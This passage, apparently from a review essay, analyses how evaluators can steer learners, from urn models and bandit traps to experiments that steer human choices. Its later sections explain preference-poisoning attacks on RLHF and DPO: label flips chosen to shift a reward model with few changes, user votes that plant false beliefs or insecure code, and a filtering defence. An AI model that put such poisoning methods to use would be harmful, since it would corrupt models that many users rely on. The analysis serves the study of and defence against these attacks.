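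An evaluator cannot rely on its influence lasting if it leaves the learner at an unstable point, such as an even split in the last urn. In *Nonconvergence to Unstable Points in Urn Models and Stochastic Approximations*, Pemantle (1990) proves that a process with steps of order 1/n cannot settle at an unstable point if noise pushes it in enough directions. After n steps, the total remaining noise is of order 1/√n. This noise has at least some fixed chance of moving the process about that far from the unstable point, and the average movement then has a fixed chance of carrying it away for good. Because this is true at every stage, the process cannot stay near the point forever. An evaluator therefore has to keep intervening to hold a learner there.

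### How likely a learner is to stay where the evaluator left it

Each stable point has a domain of attraction, the set of positions from which the average movement leads to that point. A learner inside the domain usually ends up at the stable point, but noise can carry it out of the domain first. The lock-in probability is the chance that noise doesn't carry it out.

Borkar derived a lower bound on the lock-in probability for processes with a finite number of possible limits in *On the lock-in probability of stochastic approximation* (2002). In *Avoidance of traps in stochastic approximation* (2003), he used a similar estimate to prove convergence only to stable attractors.

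Thoppe and Borkar (2015), in *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev’s Formula*, show how fast the lock-in probability approaches 1 as the steps shrink. Suppose the step size is 1/(n + 1) and the process is well inside the domain of attraction at step n₀. The probability that it fails to come close to the stable point and stay there is at most of order

√n₀ exp(−C√n₀),

where C is a positive constant that depends on the problem. A version of the bound also holds for steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n.

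If an evaluator keeps a learner in the wrong domain for long enough, the learner is therefore very unlikely to leave after the evaluator stops. But the bound assumes the learner is already in that domain. Shrinking steps make it harder for the evaluator to move an experienced learner into the wrong domain, just as they make it harder for noise to move the learner out. The bound also can't be calculated for a particular learner without an estimate of C.

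With a constant step size, the noise never disappears. Thoppe and Borkar compare this case to metastability in physics, where a system spends a long time near one stable state although a better one exists. An evaluator's influence can last a long time without being permanent, because an unusual enough run of feedback may eventually move the learner into another domain.

### How a learner can trap itself

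Some learners keep only a probability of taking each action, rather than a value for it, and this can produce a trap even when there is only one stable point. *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) studies an algorithm of this kind that came from mathematical psychology. The paper illustrates it with a fund that two traders share. If the owners check a trader's performance on a given day and find it outstanding, that trader receives part of the other's share.

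Under the algorithm, the creator posts an essay with probability X and otherwise posts a clip. After a successful essay, X rises by a fraction γ of its distance to 1. After a successful clip, X falls by a fraction γ of its current value. X doesn't change after a failure. If essays succeed 80 percent of the time under honest feedback and clips succeed 50 percent of the time, X rises on average from any value between 0 and 1, so X = 1 is stable and X = 0 is unstable.

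The creator can still end up at 0. As X approaches 0, the creator stops posting essays, and successful clips can only push X lower. The randomness that would dislodge the creator from an unstable point disappears there, so Pemantle's theorem doesn't apply. Lamberton and colleagues call this a "noiseless trap". They prove that with a constant γ, a creator who starts at X = x falls into it with a probability of at least

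(1 − x)^(1/(γp)),

where p is the success rate of clips. For γ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the exponent is 20. A creator who starts at x = 0.5 is then trapped with a probability of at least about one in a million. Suppose the platform first makes every clip succeed and every essay fail, and then returns to honest feedback after 22 clips. X has fallen to 0.049, and the same bound is now 36 percent. A brief manipulation has given the creator at least a one-in-three chance of never recovering.

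Lamberton and colleagues prove that the probability of ending at the worse option goes to zero as the step size γ does. With γ = 0.001 and X = 0.05, their upper bound on that probability is about 10 percent. The platform would need about 2,300 successful clips to lower X from 0.5 to 0.05.

Whether shrinking the step size γ removes the danger depends on how fast it shrinks. If γ is constant, X falls exponentially during a long run in which the creator posts only clips. The chances of posting an essay on each later day therefore add up to a finite number, and the run may never end. With γ = 1/(n + 1), X falls roughly like n^(−p), so these chances add up to infinity and the creator eventually tries an essay again. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this step size leads to the better option with probability 1 from any starting point above 0, whatever the success rates. A step size that shrinks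 like 1/√n doesn't have this guarantee, even though it makes a value learner's bias fade faster.

Here too, recovery can be certain but take too long to help. Suppose the manipulation leaves the creator at X = 0.05 after 1,000 posts. X then moves on average according to dX/dt = 0.3X(1 − X), where 0.3 is the difference between the success rates. It returns to 0.5 after t increases by ln(19)/0.3, or about 9.8. With γ = 1/(n + 1), that takes about 18 million posts.

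Recovery can be guaranteed even without independent random successes. Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2009) prove in *On ergodic two-armed bandits* that, with suitable step sizes, the algorithm finds the option with the better long-run average, as long as both averages converge fast enough. A manipulation that ends affects only a finite number of payoffs, so it cannot change which option has the better long-run average.

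A different update rule can also keep the learner out of the trap. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès add a penalty to the rule and prove that the learner reaches the better option even though the noiseless trap is still present. If each failed clip moves the creator slightly towards essays, the better option, a creator who posts only clips is still regularly pushed towards essays.

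### Does manipulation make a learner more vulnerable?

The influence considered so far is a false value or a lasting preference. Fathi also claims that exposure to manipulation makes a learner easier to exploit later, even if the learner leaves and returns.

He gives the learner an additional variable for vulnerability, which measures how readily it continues to take part near or below the value of its outside option. In simplified form, the rule is

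new vulnerability = old vulnerability + b × (prediction error)²,

where b is small and never negative. Every term added is zero or positive, so vulnerability can rise but never fall. When the learner leaves, the prediction errors stop and vulnerability stays where it is. Only an outside intervention that resets the variable can reduce it.

Vulnerability would let the platform in the running example earn more. If a creator came to accept a learned value of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the platform could lower its average score to 0.6 and earn 2.67 per post instead of 2. Fathi's result depends on this kind of change in tolerance, from which it follows that exposure increases the number of targets an evaluator can reach.

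But the effect is permanent only because the model leaves out recovery. If vulnerability also fell by 1 percent of its current level in each period, including periods when the learner stays away, it would halve about 69 periods after the manipulation stopped. Under constant exposure, it would level off. Whether this loss is zero is an empirical question about the learner, which we can't answer from the theory of stochastic approximation. Fathi presents the rule as a stylised model that he has not fitted to data.

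The simplified rule also doesn't distinguish manipulation from ordinary noise. Honest payments that vary as much as the coin-toss scores produce equally large prediction errors, so under this rule they would increase vulnerability just as fast. For example, selling ice cream in changeable weather would make someone easier to manipulate. To support a claim about manipulation in particular, the rule would need to depend on something that honest randomness doesn't produce.

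### Can a manipulator's effect survive in a network?

In a 2026 paper, Fathi extends the Bateson Game to networks of learners. Each learner has a belief between 0 and 1 that cooperation is in force. The belief rises when neighbours cooperate more than the learner's aspiration level and falls when they cooperate less. A manipulator also pushes the belief down. A learner with a higher belief is more likely to cooperate, so its belief also affects its neighbours' beliefs.

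After the manipulator leaves, only the influence of neighbours remains. Suppose everyone in a group has a belief of 0 but still cooperates 8 percent of the time. If the aspiration level is 50 percent, each person sees less cooperation than that, and the group stays at 0. If the aspiration level is 5 percent, each person sees more cooperation than that, so beliefs rise and the group recovers.

Fathi therefore proves irreversibility only under a condition on the trap at the bottom of the range. The result is plausible where the condition holds, because such a group can settle in more than one state, like the urn that follows the majority. A bad harvest or a false rumour that brought everyone's belief down to 0 would have the same lasting effect as manipulation.

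Fathi also corrects two errors in an earlier draft of the network theory. The comparison between groups with and without manipulation lacked a necessary hypothesis, and the argument for how the effect spreads relied on an invalid inference. The corrected results are theorems that hold under explicit assumptions. Like the vulnerability rule, they don't show that real groups meet those assumptions.

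Measuring cooperation would not be enough to test for a trap. Fathi constructs networks with the same overall level of cooperation but different distributions of belief. Two groups could therefore be equally cooperative when the manipulator leaves, but only one might recover.

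## What happens when people are the learners or the evaluators?

Several experiments have tested whether reward schedules can steer both people and programs. In the most common design, a person chooses between two options 100 times and earns a cent whenever the chosen option carries a reward. The schedule's designer wants the person to prefer one option, the target, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. A fixed feedback rule would give both options the same one-in-four chance of a reward on every trial, so the person would have no reason to prefer either. The designer can influence the person only by choosing when each option carries a reward.

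### A competition to steer people's choices

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition for such schedules to test whether quantitative models of learning steer people better than qualitative psychological principles do. In the static track, entrants submitted a complete timetable of rewards. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that assigned each trial's rewards based on the person's earlier choices. Both tracks set the rewards before the person chose, so no entrant could adjust a trial's rewards in response to that trial's choice.

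Dan and Loewenstein first tried schedules on a simulated Q-learner. They had designed some for a Q-learner and others for CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a rival model of human choice.

| Schedule | How often the Q-learner chose the target |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Static, designed for a Q-learner | 64% |
| Static, designed for CATIE | 53% |
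| Dynamic, designed for a Q-learner | 70% |
| Dynamic, designed for CATIE | 52% |

A designer with the right model did much better than the rule of thumb, but one with the wrong model did slightly worse.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. A schedule based on CATIE won the static track, and Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) presents the result as evidence that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than psychological intuition. But the margin was small, and a rival team had designed its static schedules by intuition, as one of its members explains in *Behind RaCaS*. The team placed the target's rewards early and put the other option's rewards on trials where people were unlikely to choose it, for example just after a win on the target, because people seldom switch after winning. Its best static schedule won about 64 percent of choices, which was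 not significantly different from the winner's result.

The same team won the dynamic track without a quantitative model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their program, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that a person who stays with the target can discover a pattern and see it develop. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other option's rewards on trials when it predicts that the person will choose the target and be rewarded for it, and leaves any left over until the end.

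RaCaS won 69.8 percent of choices from 262 people, about five percentage points more than the best static schedule. Since chance gives 50 percent, the static schedule, which ignored people's choices, had roughly three-quarters of the effect of RaCaS, which reacted to them. The competition therefore supports tracking the learner, but it doesn't settle whether models or intuition work better, because a model narrowly won one track and intuition won the other.

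### Did people pay for following the pattern?

Participants under RaCaS collected 25.4 rewards on average, about as many as they would have received by choosing at random. Someone who chose either option every time would also have collected exactly 25, so the average participant had no regret in the sense used earlier. RaCaS still led people to choose the target more than twice as often as the other option. Regret can therefore be a poor test of whether someone has influenced a learner.

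Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly, choosing the target between 40 and 60 percent of the time, collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. This difference fits the way RaCaS works, because it often left many of the other option's rewards until the final trials, when only people who were still willing to explore could find them. The difference doesn't show that dividing choices evenly would have helped everyone equally.

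A learner that cared only about rewards would also have come to prefer the target in the experiment by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues. About three-quarters of the rewards participants found were on the target side, so roughly 27 percent of target choices were rewarded, compared with about 21 percent of the others. The result therefore doesn't establish their claim that people value regularity itself, which they take to mean that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare RaCaS with a schedule that gives rewards equally often but irregularly. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people liked the predictability, felt in control or simply responded to the rewards.

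### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same task but trained a program to steer people. They first trained a small neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. They then used reinforcement learning to train the program, called the adversary, to steer this network towards the target.

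During the real experiment, the network received each person's choices and rewards as input, and the adversary used the network's internal state to assign the next rewards. The adversary resembles the strategic player in Arslantas and colleagues' work, which tracks a Q-learner by running a copy of its updates, but Dezfouli and colleagues had to estimate the update rule from data. Their adversary also set the rewards for both options before the person made each choice.

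The adversary got 157 people to choose its target option 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest this difference may be because the people in the experiment differed from those whose choices trained the network. They also warn that, more generally, an adversary may push people into situations that the training data did not cover, where the network predicts poorly.

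To work well, the adversary had to be trained for the kind of learner it faced. An adversary trained on simulated Q-learners steered Q-learners to the target action in 73.4 percent of choices, but steered the network that imitated people there in only 58.1 percent. The adversary trained for people managed only 55.2 percent with Q-learners. So results about steering Q-learners are an uncertain guide to how well the same schedules would work on people, even in this simple task.

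In simulations, the adversary assigned the other option's rewards to trials when the network was likely to choose the target, so the network was unlikely to receive them. Against a learner that tended to alternate, for example, the adversary waited until the learner had tried the other option and received no reward. It then assigned that option a reward on the next trial, when the learner usually went back to the target.

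This strategy is imperfect when the adversary has to act first. A person who chooses the target 75 percent of the time will find about a quarter of the rewards hidden on the other side. If the adversary could place rewards after seeing each choice, it could use up one of the other option's rewards, unseen, every time the person chose the target. After 25 target choices, the other option would have no rewards left, and the adversary would still have met its quota exactly. The experiments therefore understate what an evaluator could do under the same quota if it chose rewards after seeing each action.

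Dezfouli and colleagues also ran an experiment without rewards. People had to press a key for one kind of picture and not press it for a rarer kind. The adversary chose only the order of the pictures, without seeing anyone's responses. The 139 people who saw its order made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 under a random order. This shows that an adversary can influence people through the order of the pictures, without giving feedback on their actions.

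### Repaying trust after seeing it

In their third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues let the adversary respond after the person had acted. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units and could send any number of them to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. People generally invested more after a generous repayment.

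The adversary played the trustee. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, faced 209 people. It began with high repayments and then cut them sharply, returning nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75 percent to encourage a larger investment. As with Guruganesh and colleagues' free-fall contract, paying well and then stopping depends on knowing when the relationship will end.

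A second version, which played against 155 people, tried to make both sides' total earnings equal. It also repaid a lot early on to build trust, because it can't equalise earnings in a round if the investor sends fewer than 5 units. An investor who sends 4, for example, keeps 16, while the trustee has at most 12. The fair trustee left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than a trustee that chose repayments at random, while the self-interested trustee earned more than either of these two.

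The random trustee is easy to outperform, however. It returns half of the tripled amount on average, or 1.5 units for each unit invested, and keeps 1.5. A trustee using a fixed rule could return 25 percent two-thirds of the time and 50 percent otherwise. The investor would get back 1 unit for each unit invested, on average, and the trustee would keep 2. The trustee could make investing worthwhile by returning 50 percent slightly more often. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their experiment shows that an adversary can profit by responding to people's trust, but not that it needs to respond to their trust to profit.

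### The same outcome in different company

Under the update rule used so far, a reward of 0.4 counts as 0.4 whatever else the learner sees. People may instead judge an outcome against a reference point, such as what the alternative would have given or what is normal in the situation. Receiving nothing can then seem good when the alternative was a loss, and bad when it was a gain.

In *Reference-point dependent reinforcement learning in humans and rats*, psychologist Stefano Palminteri, Lachlan Ferguson and their colleagues conclude that both species encode values relative to their context. Because rats do this too, it is unlikely to be specific to human reasoning. According to a summary by Bordeaux Neurocampus, relative encoding makes learning more efficient in variable environments but also systematically distorts choices.

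Relative values would give the platform in the running example an easy way to influence the creator. Suppose that after each post the platform also shows what a similar post scored, and the creator subtracts half of that score from their own before learning from it. The effect of a neutral score of 0.4 then depends on the comparison score.

| Shown beside the creator's 0.4 | Creator learns from |
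|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| A similar post that earned 1 | −0.1 |
| A similar post that lost 0.6 | 0.7 |

The weight of one half is invented, but any positive weight has an effect in the same direction. By always giving neutral scores and showing losses of 0.6, the platform could hold the learned value of posting at 0.7 and earn 4 per post instead of 2. The creator would receive only 0.4, well below the outside option. Even if every figure the platform shows is true, the average-feedback identity no longer protects the creator's actual income, just as it doesn't when a dashboard overstates payments.

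Showing people what they missed can therefore correct a low opinion of an option they have stopped trying, but it can also have an opposing effect by changing how they value the option they chose.

Outcomes can influence people even when they have nothing to learn from them. Someone who already knows a lottery's exact odds learns nothing more about them from the result. Yet studies have generally found that showing results changes how much risk people take, according to *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026). Those studies disagree about the consequences and the cause, so Nasioulas and colleagues ran seven experiments to separate two competing explanations. If the effect is general, telling a creator the odds of each score would not fully protect them from the influence of the scores.

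### Praise as a comment

Human evaluators may depart from a fixed rule, or use one that misleads the learner, without meaning harm. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked people to train virtual dogs to reach a house by following a path around a garden. After each step, the trainer gave feedback on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

Ho and colleagues studied how trainers expect a dog to interpret this feedback. A reward-maximising dog plans ahead to collect as many treats as it can, while a dog that takes feedback as a comment on its actions learns that a praised step was right and a punished one wrong. The difference matters only if the learner takes future rewards into account, so it doesn't arise for the single-situation learner in most of the examples above.

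In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 single steps by different dogs. Together, the steps covered every possible move on the map. Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a loop that starts along the path, cuts back through the garden and returns to the starting point. The loop earned an average of +1.20, and its total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers. Trainers punished the steps into the garden, but not enough to cancel their praise for the other steps.

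A patient reward-maximiser would go round this loop forever. The correct route has six steps, so it earns at most 6 in praise, while looping forever is worth about 20 to a dog with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Unlike the rewards added in classical reward shaping, the trainers' praise did not cancel out over the loop.

The trainers fell into two main groups of 17 each. One group rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The other rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect treats by walking back and forth. Only one trainer gave feedback suited to a reward-maximiser. Most trainers did not assume that dogs ignore future treats, since 92 percent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

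This experiment shows that the policy with the most reward may not be the one the evaluator meant to teach. This problem remains even if the evaluator's rule is fixed, when learning theory can guarantee that a learner finds the policy with the most reward. The experiment doesn't show trainers changing their rule as a dog learns, because each dog took only one step.

### Feedback that changes as the learner improves

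In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. The dog's steps were scripted, so that it appeared to improve and then took the profitable loop on the last day. Trainers noticed the improvement and gave less praise for correct steps as the days went on. On the last day, 24 of the 37 trainers still gave the loop a positive total, but the average fell to +0.67.

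The same person praised the same step less later in training, so these trainers were not using a fixed feedback rule. Their rule was closer to a learner-tracking one, though they tracked the dog's behaviour rather than its learned values, which they could not see.

Other researchers have found similar changes. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) cites a social program called Cobot, whose users gave it exponentially less reward as it improved. It also cites MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), who treat human feedback as dependent on the learner's current policy. They interpret a trainer's score as an action's advantage, or how much better the action is than what the learner usually does.

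Such scores can mislead a learner that treats them as ordinary rewards. Suppose a greedy learner averages 0.2 early in training and tries a mediocre action worth 0.6. The trainer gives it a score of 0.4. Later the learner nearly always takes the best action, which is worth 1, and its average rises to 0.95. The best action now earns a score of only 0.05, so its learned value drifts down towards 0.05. Once this falls below 0.4, the learner returns to the mediocre action, whose learned value is still 0.4. That action now gets a score of −0.35, so the learner soon stops choosing it, but the same thing may happen with any other action that the trainer praised early on.

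The consequences are worse if the learner has an outside option that the trainer does not score. If that option is worth 0.3, the learner eventually takes it, even though the best action is worth 1. The learner mistakes the trainer's low score, which was meant as "no better than usual", for a low payoff. An algorithm can avoid this mistake by treating the feedback as an advantage instead of a reward.

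### Judging one performance against another

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether what people have just seen affects their ratings. In six trials with a total of 900 participants, people watched recordings of programs playing the video games Pong, Beam Rider or Breakout. Each person first rated a poor, moderate or expert program on a five-point scale, and then rated a moderate one. They gave each rating after the game, and the programs did not learn from the ratings.

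In all three games, people rated the moderate player higher after seeing a poor player, and lower after seeing an expert, than did people who rated a moderate player first. Ramesh and colleagues recruited 150 people for each trial and excluded those who failed questions about the task, which left between 99 and 115 for the main comparisons. The effect was less clear in two of the additional trials. In one, people could see the score in Pong, and seeing an expert first no longer lowered their ratings significantly. In the other, the player they judged was already 80 percent of the way through its training, and seeing a poor player or an expert first made no significant difference, perhaps because the player they judged looked almost as good as the expert.

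This also departs from a fixed rule, since the score for a performance depends on the previous performance, but it need not mislead a learner. Suppose the evaluator adds to each score half the change in quality since the last performance. A good performance then raises its own score but lowers the next one by the same amount. Over a long run these adjustments almost cancel out, much as they do in reward shaping, so the behaviour with the highest true value still receives the highest total score.

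Ramesh and colleagues simulated a more persistent bias, in which the evaluator compares the learner with its own best past performance. They multiplied the game's rewards by a factor that fell as the learner's best past performance improved, and trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on these scaled rewards. They tried linear and exponential decreases in the factor, and different intervals for updating it. The table shows average scores near the end of training.

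| Game | True rewards | Linear, updated once halfway | Exponential, updated once halfway | Linear, updated at every record | Exponential, updated at every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The drop in performance of up to 98 percent that Ramesh and colleagues emphasise comes from the worst cases, such as Breakout with an exponential reduction. A single linear reduction halfway through training was followed by higher scores in all four games, and in Beam Rider the score doubled. Ramesh and colleagues also chose the size and timing of the reductions themselves rather than estimating them from the ratings. The simulations therefore show that a drifting standard can ruin training, but they don't measure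 how much damage real evaluators do.

In games without penalties, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the damage must come from changes in that number during training or from rewards that become too small to learn from. According to Bahrpeyma, the relationship between how quickly feedback adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved. If an evaluator's standards eventually settle, a value learner can adjust to the final standard under the same conditions that let it recover from a manipulation that has ended. But if the standards keep rising with the learner's performance, the convergence theorem for fixed rules doesn't apply.

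## Can strategic raters steer a language model trained on their feedback?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company has a language model write pairs of answers and asks raters which answer in each pair is better. The training software turns these votes into a reward for each answer and adjusts the model to produce answers with high rewards. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the raters evaluate concrete outputs of the model. Like the platform in the running example, they therefore have the advantage of seeing the action before they choose the feedback.

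Raters have less freedom than the platform, however. They can only vote for one answer or the other, and the company combines their votes with those of many other people. The company also usually collects the votes before training, so raters cannot react to the reward as it changes.

### From votes to rewards

RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 as the backbone of reward modelling. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

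P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Let g be the gap r(A) − r(B), and suppose that a share p of the votes go to A. The software picks the gap that makes the observed votes most likely, which means maximising

p ln σ(g) + (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)).

The derivative of this expression is p − σ(g), the observed share of votes for A minus the predicted share. This is a prediction error, and the fit is best where it equals zero. The fitted gap is therefore

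g = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If honest raters prefer A 80 percent of the time, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If a group that always votes for B supplies a share s of the votes, A's share falls to 0.8(1 − s). The gap reaches zero when A's share is one half, which happens when the group supplies 37.5 percent of the votes.

A smaller group can still move the gap within a range. With 10 percent of the votes, it can put A's share anywhere from 72 to 82 percent, and the gap anywhere from 0.94 to 1.52. To reach any point in this range, the group only has to vote for B in a constant proportion of cases. A fixed rule is also enough under the convex-hull condition for a learned value.

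The second stage of training can magnify the effect. In this stage, the language model is trained to maximize the fitted reward, r, minus a penalty, with weight τ, for departing from a reference model. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/τ). The table uses τ = 0.1 and a reference model that writes A and B equally often.

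| Votes from the group | A's share of all votes | Reward gap | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 | Almost always |
| 30% | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |

The group has little effect until it is close to the threshold, and then a few more votes reverse the model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Procaccia et al., 2026) analyses a similar amplification when nobody is acting strategically. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, training against the learned reward can make the model agree with users more often, even when the users are wrong.

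Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the votes, using the same formula but no separate reward model. In theory, it produces the same final model.

### When answers share features

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. In the simplest version, it does so with a weight for each feature, like the learners described earlier whose actions share features. Let θ be the list of weights. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two answers, and let wᵢ be 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The best fit then satisfies

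Σ wᵢxᵢ = Σ σ(θ·xᵢ)xᵢ.

The votes appear only in the sum on the left, so two sets of votes that give the same sum produce the same reward model. An attacker can therefore look for the set that requires the fewest changes.

Suppose the only feature is length. In 100 comparisons the answers differ in length by 1, and in 20 they differ by 3. Honest raters don't care about length, so the longer answer wins half the time and the fitted weight is zero. An attacker who wants a weight of 0.5 could flip votes until the longer answer wins as often as that weight predicts in each group, which takes about 19 flips. A flip in the second group moves the sum that determines the fitted weight three times as far as a flip in the first. If the attacker flips all 10 votes for the shorter answer in the second group and 2 in the first, the weight slightly exceeds the target after 12 flips.

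Kusaka and colleagues solve the general problem and find that the attacker usually saves more when there are many comparisons and few features. Each additional feature adds a sum that the attacker has to match.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a minimum number of flips for a version of DPO with similar features. Each flip moves the fitting equation by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights. The number of flips needed is therefore at least the total movement required divided by the largest movement one flip can cause. In the length example, the required movement is 31.3 and the largest per flip is 3, so an attack needs at least 11 flips. Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, but the paper gives approximate methods and tests that can sometimes prove that no attack of a given size will work.

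### What votes cannot reveal

In *The Mechanism of Manipulation*, Fathi claims that preference data alone do not identify the reward when the rater is strategic. He states that the reward models such a rater can produce generally form a surface, whose dimension is the smaller of the number of weights in the reward and the number of independent ways the rater can vary its votes.

This count follows from the fitting equation. Suppose the reward has ten weights, the comparisons together cover all ten features, and the rater controls the votes on three kinds of comparison with independent feature differences. The rater can then move the left-hand sum in three independent directions. Each value of the sum gives exactly one set of weights, so the rater can reach a three-dimensional set of reward models in the ten-dimensional space of weights. A rater who controlled ten independent kinds of comparison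 could move the weights in every direction.

Votes can fail to identify honest raters' preferences under much weaker conditions. Suppose the votes on A and B are evenly split. The raters may be indifferent. Or honest raters may prefer A 80 percent of the time, while a group that always picks B casts 37.5 percent of the votes. Or honest raters may prefer A two-thirds of the time, while the group casts 25 percent. The fitted gap between A and B is zero in all three cases. More votes from the same people would measure the split more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

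The same is true of a single rater. Someone who always votes according to another person's preferences casts the same votes as that person would. Most of Fathi's result is therefore that a consistent liar cannot be detected from labels alone. The theorem adds a count of the directions in which the liar can move the reward. The fitted reward can still be unique, as in the example above, but the votes leave uncertain how it relates to what honest raters want.

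### How few dishonest votes change a model?

The first studies of poisoned preference data, from 2023 and 2024, mostly changed a model's style or planted hidden triggers. They often assumed the attacker could write both the prompts and the answers. More recent work assumes a less powerful attacker.

Kusaka and colleagues consider a rater who can change votes but not answers. They trained three open models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO, using an earlier attack that flips 5 percent of the votes to make a model write longer answers. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, answers were 25 to 44 percent longer than those of a model trained on the original votes, and on a dataset of about 161,000 they were 55 to 163 percent longer.

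Kusaka and colleagues then removed 8 to 13 percent of the flips on the smaller dataset as unnecessary. The attack stayed almost as strong on two models and became stronger on the third. On the larger dataset they removed 20 to 30 percent, but the attack became weaker. For one model, the increase in length fell from 55 to 27 percent. The attacker still has to change thousands of votes, and needs to see the whole labelled dataset to choose them well.

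*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote answers up or down. Companies that retrain a model on such votes give everyone the retrained model, so one person's votes could affect the answers other users see. The platform had to wait for the creator to make a clip, but this user can write prompts that sometimes make the model give a false answer, and then upvote that answer.

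In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were malicious. They mostly used single up or down votes instead of pairs. They tested whether the model would choose the attacker's answer over the correct one in multiple-choice questions, or give that answer to an open question.

| Attacker's aim | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
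|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 5% | 65% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure computer code | Not stated | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only for a drop in that score would not notice the attack. But the multiple-choice results overstate how readily the model volunteers a false claim. In a preliminary experiment with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, the model produced the false content in only 16 percent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do, such as writing insecure code, than to replace a fact.

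Results were also weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open ones, but call these effects comparable to their main results. They did not alter any live commercial system, and such systems may filter votes in ways outsiders cannot test.

### Does the share of votes matter, or the number?

For false financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones were enough for a success rate of 73 percent on multiple-choice questions. Success depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share. This seems to conflict with the 37.5 percent threshold and with a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues. According to Yang and colleagues, that analysis shows that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size.

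The likely explanation is that the attackers face different amounts of opposition. The threshold of 37.5 percent assumes that honest raters vote on the same pair. In the experiment, the ordinary examples were about other subjects, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that they therefore did little to offset the malicious ones. In the fitting equation, an honest vote offsets a dishonest one only if the two comparisons share features. If no honest rater compares A with B, a dishonest group supplies all the votes on that pair, even if it supplies only 1 percent of the dataset.

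A large dataset therefore protects popular subjects better than obscure ones. To guard against strategic votes on an obscure subject, a company has to collect honest votes on that subject too.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

In an October 2026 follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai propose defending DPO by removing the comparisons whose votes would do the most damage if flipped. This damage depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, so the company can calculate it without knowing which votes are dishonest. It must, however, set an upper limit, K, on the number of flips. It then removes the K most influential comparisons or, in a softer version, gives them less weight.

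After removal, each of the K flips can do no more damage than the most influential remaining comparison. But the company also loses honest votes, which biases the result even if nobody attacks.

In the length example, setting K to 12 would remove 12 of the 20 comparisons with a large difference in length. If those 12 were chosen at random, an attacker who had not expected the removal would typically get a weight of about 0.34 instead of 0.51. An attacker who had expected it could choose its 12 flips from the remaining comparisons and still get about 0.50, because the removed votes would have helped keep the weight down. The defence works best when influence is concentrated in a few comparisons and the attacker has targeted those.

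### Can a company make honesty the best strategy?

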